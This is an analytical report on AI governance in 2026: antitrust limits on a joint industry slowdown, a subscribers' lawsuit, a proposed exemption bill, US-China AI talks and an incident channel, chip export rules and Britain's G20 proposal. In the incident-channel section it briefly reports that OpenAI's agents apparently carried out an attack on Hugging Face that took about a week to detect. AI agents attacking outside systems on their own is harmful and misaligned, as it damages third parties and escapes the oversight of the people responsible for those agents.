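Companies can be nervous about sharing even lawful warnings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has discussed how to identify distillation by Chinese laboratories. Its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it. In late 2024 the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

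Companies can abuse common tests, as a dispute over electrical conduit (the tubing that protects wires) showed. In 1980 a private association was deciding whether its safety code should allow plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The manufacturers had a safety argument, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes, but they also wanted to keep out a cheaper product. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel-conduit maker from antitrust liability. An AI standards group would be less open to this kind of abuse if it kept its membership balanced and let developers show that their systems are safe by methods other than the common tests.

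Another law gives qualifying standards organisations rule-of-reason treatment and limits the damages they might owe, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. It does not permit companies to use a standards meeting to agree on release dates.

A slowdown is the hardest to defend, but the legal risk depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer and others building similar models pause their work. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a pact, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk between these two, since one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

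Felstead points out that commitments, monitoring and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Economists use the same repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain cartels. A price-fixing agreement is more likely to last if its members can quickly detect and punish secret price cuts. A joint slowdown depends on the kind of cooperation that antitrust law tries to prevent.

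### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

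The plaintiffs' main evidence in the antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs also cite the open letter that AI employees published in July. They accept that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer warned that it could kill everyone if private agreements controlled its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

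The plaintiffs need to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may reach the same decision independently. Praising a proposal in public is weaker evidence than promising to follow it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, which shows contact between them. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks seemed to concern safety cooperation, not a broader slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to separate the effects of any agreement from those of delays that each company chose for its own reasons.

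SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling does not settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

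### The exemption before Congress

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about threats, which is the purpose reports often give for it. It would also let them agree to delay the training or release of AI to reduce certain risks, including weapons development, theft by hostile states and loss of human control.

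Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval. The public would not see the notice. If sued, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. The government could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risks worse overall.

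The purpose test would be hard to apply to a company with mixed motives. Suppose two leading developers postpone their next models for three months because they fear an accident, and each also saves $200 million by competing less. The developers and a plaintiff would disagree about whether the saving was the purpose of the delay or a side effect. Internal documents might settle the question, but the developers could not be sure, when they agreed to the delay, that they would win in court.

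Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, also placed the proposal in that bill. But a Senate vote to begin debating the bill failed in July, and the debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

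### Would a wider exemption help?

Supporters of the bill cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a specific exemption the next year. Just Security's article, written by people who advised on the AI bill, argues that new agency guidance would again fall short because it would not stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs or under state law. The subscribers' lawsuit, filed the following month, was an example of that risk.

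Current and former antitrust officials are more sceptical. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine collaboration on safety and security is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offering a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver for its current safety talks. These assurances are convincing for technical warnings but much less so for limits on how fast companies develop AI, which the 2014 cybersecurity statement did not cover either.

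The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request "a ruse".

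Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would instead give smaller developers time to catch up. It would mainly hurt customers, who would wait longer for better products. Smaller developers would be at greater risk if the leaders also persuaded the government to impose their standards on everyone, or agreed not to sell their models to competitors.

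The government could also supervise an agreement under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. The president would have to initiate it, and the attorney general would have to find that national defence required it and that no less restrictive arrangement would work. Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy, but he has rejected calls to slow AI.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at stated capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also bind developers who refused to join a voluntary pause. But the leading companies would know more than legislators about where to set the thresholds, and they could legally lobby together for the ones that suited them.

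## What have rival governments agreed about AI safety?

A law that made American developers stop at certain capability thresholds would not bind Chinese developers, so restricting both would take an agreement between their governments. Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, by American accounts, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the AI systems either country may build.

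### Declarations and proposals before 2026

Governments signed or proposed several agreements on AI between 2023 and 2025:

| Initiative | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | 28 countries recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promise to study the risks together | A political statement that nobody monitors |
| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Binding duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Needs five ratifications to take effect and did not have them at the end of 2025 |
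| **Lima statement, 2024** | The United States and China agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A political statement without inspections |
| **Paris statement, 2025** | About 60 countries, including China, support "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain refused to sign |
| **United Nations panel and dialogue, 2025** | 40 scientists assess the evidence on AI, and governments meet to discuss it | The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 despite American opposition, and planned dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
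| **World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025** | China proposes a global body with headquarters in Shanghai | Still a proposal at the end of 2025 |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is unusual for a text about catastrophic risk. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but the signatories never appointed anyone to check what they did about those risks.

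Britain and the United States had different objections to the Paris statement. The British government said the statement was unclear about how global governance would work in practice and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the summit. China signed, but the statement required almost nothing of it, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept real limits.

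The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The United States signed it under President Biden, but China has not signed it. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments can exempt work that protects their national security, so it would hardly affect military rivalry even if every signatory ratified it.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

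Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the US-China talks in Geneva as modest. Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, calls that statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, which Asia Society blames mainly on how Washington had staffed them.

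### A dialogue under two names

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026 despite tensions over AI. In April the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). Trump and Xi still agreed in Beijing in May to hold official talks on AI, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). In June the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent then led the American preparations for the talks.

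Expectations for the first meeting of the US-China AI talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that it would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

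The United States and China described their agreement differently. The United States said both countries would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China said it valued the American use of that term, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability, which don't yet exist. So a Chinese official who understood the term as researchers do might see no duty to report an accident with an ordinary model. The two governments could avoid this by listing the kinds of system and incident they mean.

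In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

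### Tighter chip controls

Later that week the American government tightened the rules that keep its best AI chips from China. The Commerce Department announced the change on 15 November and filed the rule the next day. It took effect on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore pursuing a safety dialogue with China while restricting China's computing power.

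The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries. Under a new rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the combined power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

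At the speed assumed earlier for chips in hidden data centres, 750 chips would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies at a scale well below that of a leading training run. A company might stay under the limit by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

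The rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that its export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to change the law.

Export controls limit a rival's AI development without limiting one's own. Whether a customer needs a licence depends on who owns the customer, regardless of how carefully it tests its models. Suppliers have to keep records of how data centres check their customers. Only the US government can demand this information for now, though inspectors under a future treaty would want something similar.

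Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the rule to public concern about chips reaching China illegally and to the prospect of close scrutiny from Congress, so the rule's timing may not have been a message to Xi.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and left the disputes over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

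Bessent was more specific the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent left the scope of the agreement unclear, referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major" military operations. If a general ordered an attack but let an AI system choose the targets, the order would satisfy a rule requiring humans to decide whether to launch major operations, but the system's choices would break a rule requiring humans to make all military decisions. It is unclear from Xinhua's report which version Xi accepted, because the remarks it attributed to him concerned human control in general.

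Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported that Trump said the two countries could establish the safeguards together.

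Claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" therefore overstate the outcome. Trump announced an intention, and neither Bessent's account nor Xi's reported remarks included a minimum standard for a model or a developer. His announcement was still a change for Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### What an incident channel needs

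The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warn that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. An early explanation might prevent that. But in September it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

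Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that before the two countries could warn each other about AI accidents, both would need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report most such incidents to a state agency, which is far too slow for a crisis.

Fast reporting rules would not help if the company did not know what had happened. OpenAI says it took about a week from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents had probably carried it out. If they had attacked a Chinese ministry instead, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week, when Chinese officials might already have been considering how to respond.

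The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for sending a warning. Triolo suggested that they might warn each other when an AI agent enters websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Officials might then have to report many harmless intrusions. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. With that threshold, officials could stay silent about an agent that had entered a government network and damaged nothing, even though this would look very much like spying.

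Each side would need technical staff who could judge reports and reach the right people quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both countries' leaders should be told immediately of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

The hardest requirement is that the other side believe the message. Suppose Beijing detects an attack by an American AI agent and thinks there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate. Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington would say so after 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls only to

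(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

If Washington also sent the agent's activity logs, Chinese engineers could compare them with their own records. If Washington could produce convincing logs after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving such logs would lower the probability that the incident was deliberate to about 5%. This evidence would make the channel much more useful, but it could also reveal how the agent works or which weakness it exploited. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

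A Chinese expert quoted in *AI Safety in China* recommends that the two governments hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, so that they have practised before a real emergency. She also recommends technical exchanges on testing, but considers a sweeping agreement between the two countries unrealistic.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get a wider agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over the group's presidency for 2027, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the leaders' summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

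The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

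If governments turned the second guardrail into law with a deadline, it could supply the domestic reports that an incident channel needs. The rule on independent experts resembles the access that Anthropic has given METR's staff, but a government could make such access compulsory and stop a company from withdrawing it.

The rule on human control would change little if regulators had to show that a model was uncontrollable before they could stop it, but it could halt the most advanced work if developers had to show that people could control a model before they built it. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

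Burnham's office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. The details had apparently not appeared by 4 December, when The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Burnham had yet to outline his ideas to the G20.

The AI Security Institute had published a related plan in October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements, which it couldn't do anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

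Friendly governments are closer to having a shared test. The international network of AI institutes completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China still does not belong to the network, and American funding for this work is small. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

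Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any limit it disliked. Burnham would then have to choose between a weak agreement that both might sign and a stronger one without them.

### States without frontier developers

Most G20 members have no frontier AI company, though they can still influence what governments discuss. Turbov argues that countries gain power by hosting the meetings where others set terms. The South-East Asian association ASEAN works with the United States on compatible standards and with China on its governance initiative, without fully adopting either approach. The African Union has asked since 2022 for AI rules based on African philosophy and ethics, and in 2024 it called for global arrangements to reflect the views of the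 global South.

Voluntary principles can also spread through such meetings. Turbov cites the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. By 2024 the G20 had endorsed them and national strategies referred to them. The G20 lets members recognise each other's rules if those rules meet the same broad principles, so a country can take part without copying American or European law.

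Britain has some of the same convening power, and more technical expertise than most states. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten principles on responsible AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI told the Associated Press that Britain could bring such people together partly because it was not competing with the United States and China (WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). The organisers did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

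The November chip rule shows that hosting a meeting may bring little influence when a great power thinks its security is at stake. Washington added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it thought these countries might pass them on. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier reports them. Singapore belongs to the same network of AI institutes as the United States but still needs American permission for many of its chips.

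These countries may end up doing much of the checking. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. That information could help enforce American export controls. It could also help an international inspectorate find large training runs, if Malaysia and others agreed to share it.

### How deep do the agreements go?

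The results so far thin out as agreements become deeper, in Downs and colleagues' sense of asking more of governments:

| Level | What governments have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Communication** | The US-China dialogue and a planned incident channel | An announced threshold and national reporting duties to support it |
| **Shared principles** | The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima statement and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | Precise definitions and a way to detect breaches |
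| **Common tests** | Guidance from a network that includes the United States but not China | A test that both countries accept, and an agreed consequence for failing it |
| **Limits on development** | Nothing between the United States and China | A cap on training or capabilities, with verification |

The levels overlap a little. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of testing practices, which might eventually lead to a common test. Even then, each government could run the test and decide for itself how to respond to the result. A shared principle can also require more than a shared test if a government takes the principle seriously enough to give up a weapon.

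The agreements between Washington and Beijing are also new, and negotiators may not have had time to reach harder subjects in the two months between the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the Bletchley Declaration, which was three years old by then and had produced no limits.

### Which theory predicts this pattern?

Realists would expect rivals to agree first on measures that don't change the balance of power. An incident channel can prevent an accidental conflict without slowing either country's AI development. Washington tightened the chip rule while discussing shared dangers, which fits the realist account particularly well. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. Bessent came close to saying the same when he insisted that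 the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Institutionalists would predict much the same early results for a different reason. They expect governments that can't detect cheating to start by sharing information and to avoid strict commitments, as Fearon's model of bargaining also implies. The chip controls are less of a problem for this view than they might seem, because Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections. That offer would be worth less if China no longer needed the chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own.

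A constructivist would pay more attention to the language. Biden and Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, and Xi, Bessent and Burnham all spoke of human control in November 2026. Human control could be an early norm that governments will later find hard to reject. But it is easy to support while nobody has defined it, and convenient for a government that wants to reassure the public without slowing its companies.

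All three theories can explain a shallow agreement, so the existing record isn't enough to choose between them. Later behaviour would be better evidence. If Washington exchanged better chips for Chinese inspections and both sides kept the bargain, institutionalists could claim a success. If an army gave up a useful autonomous weapon because officers thought it wrong to leave the decision to a machine, constructivists would have evidence that a norm had changed what the army wanted. Realists would find it difficult to explain a limit that favoured one country and still lasted for years.

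The incident channel may provide an earlier test. The trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027. If relations worsened after that and both governments still sent truthful warnings about their own embarrassing accidents, the channel would be more than a product of good relations between Trump and Xi. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the limited results in September might already be close to the most that the current relationship could support.
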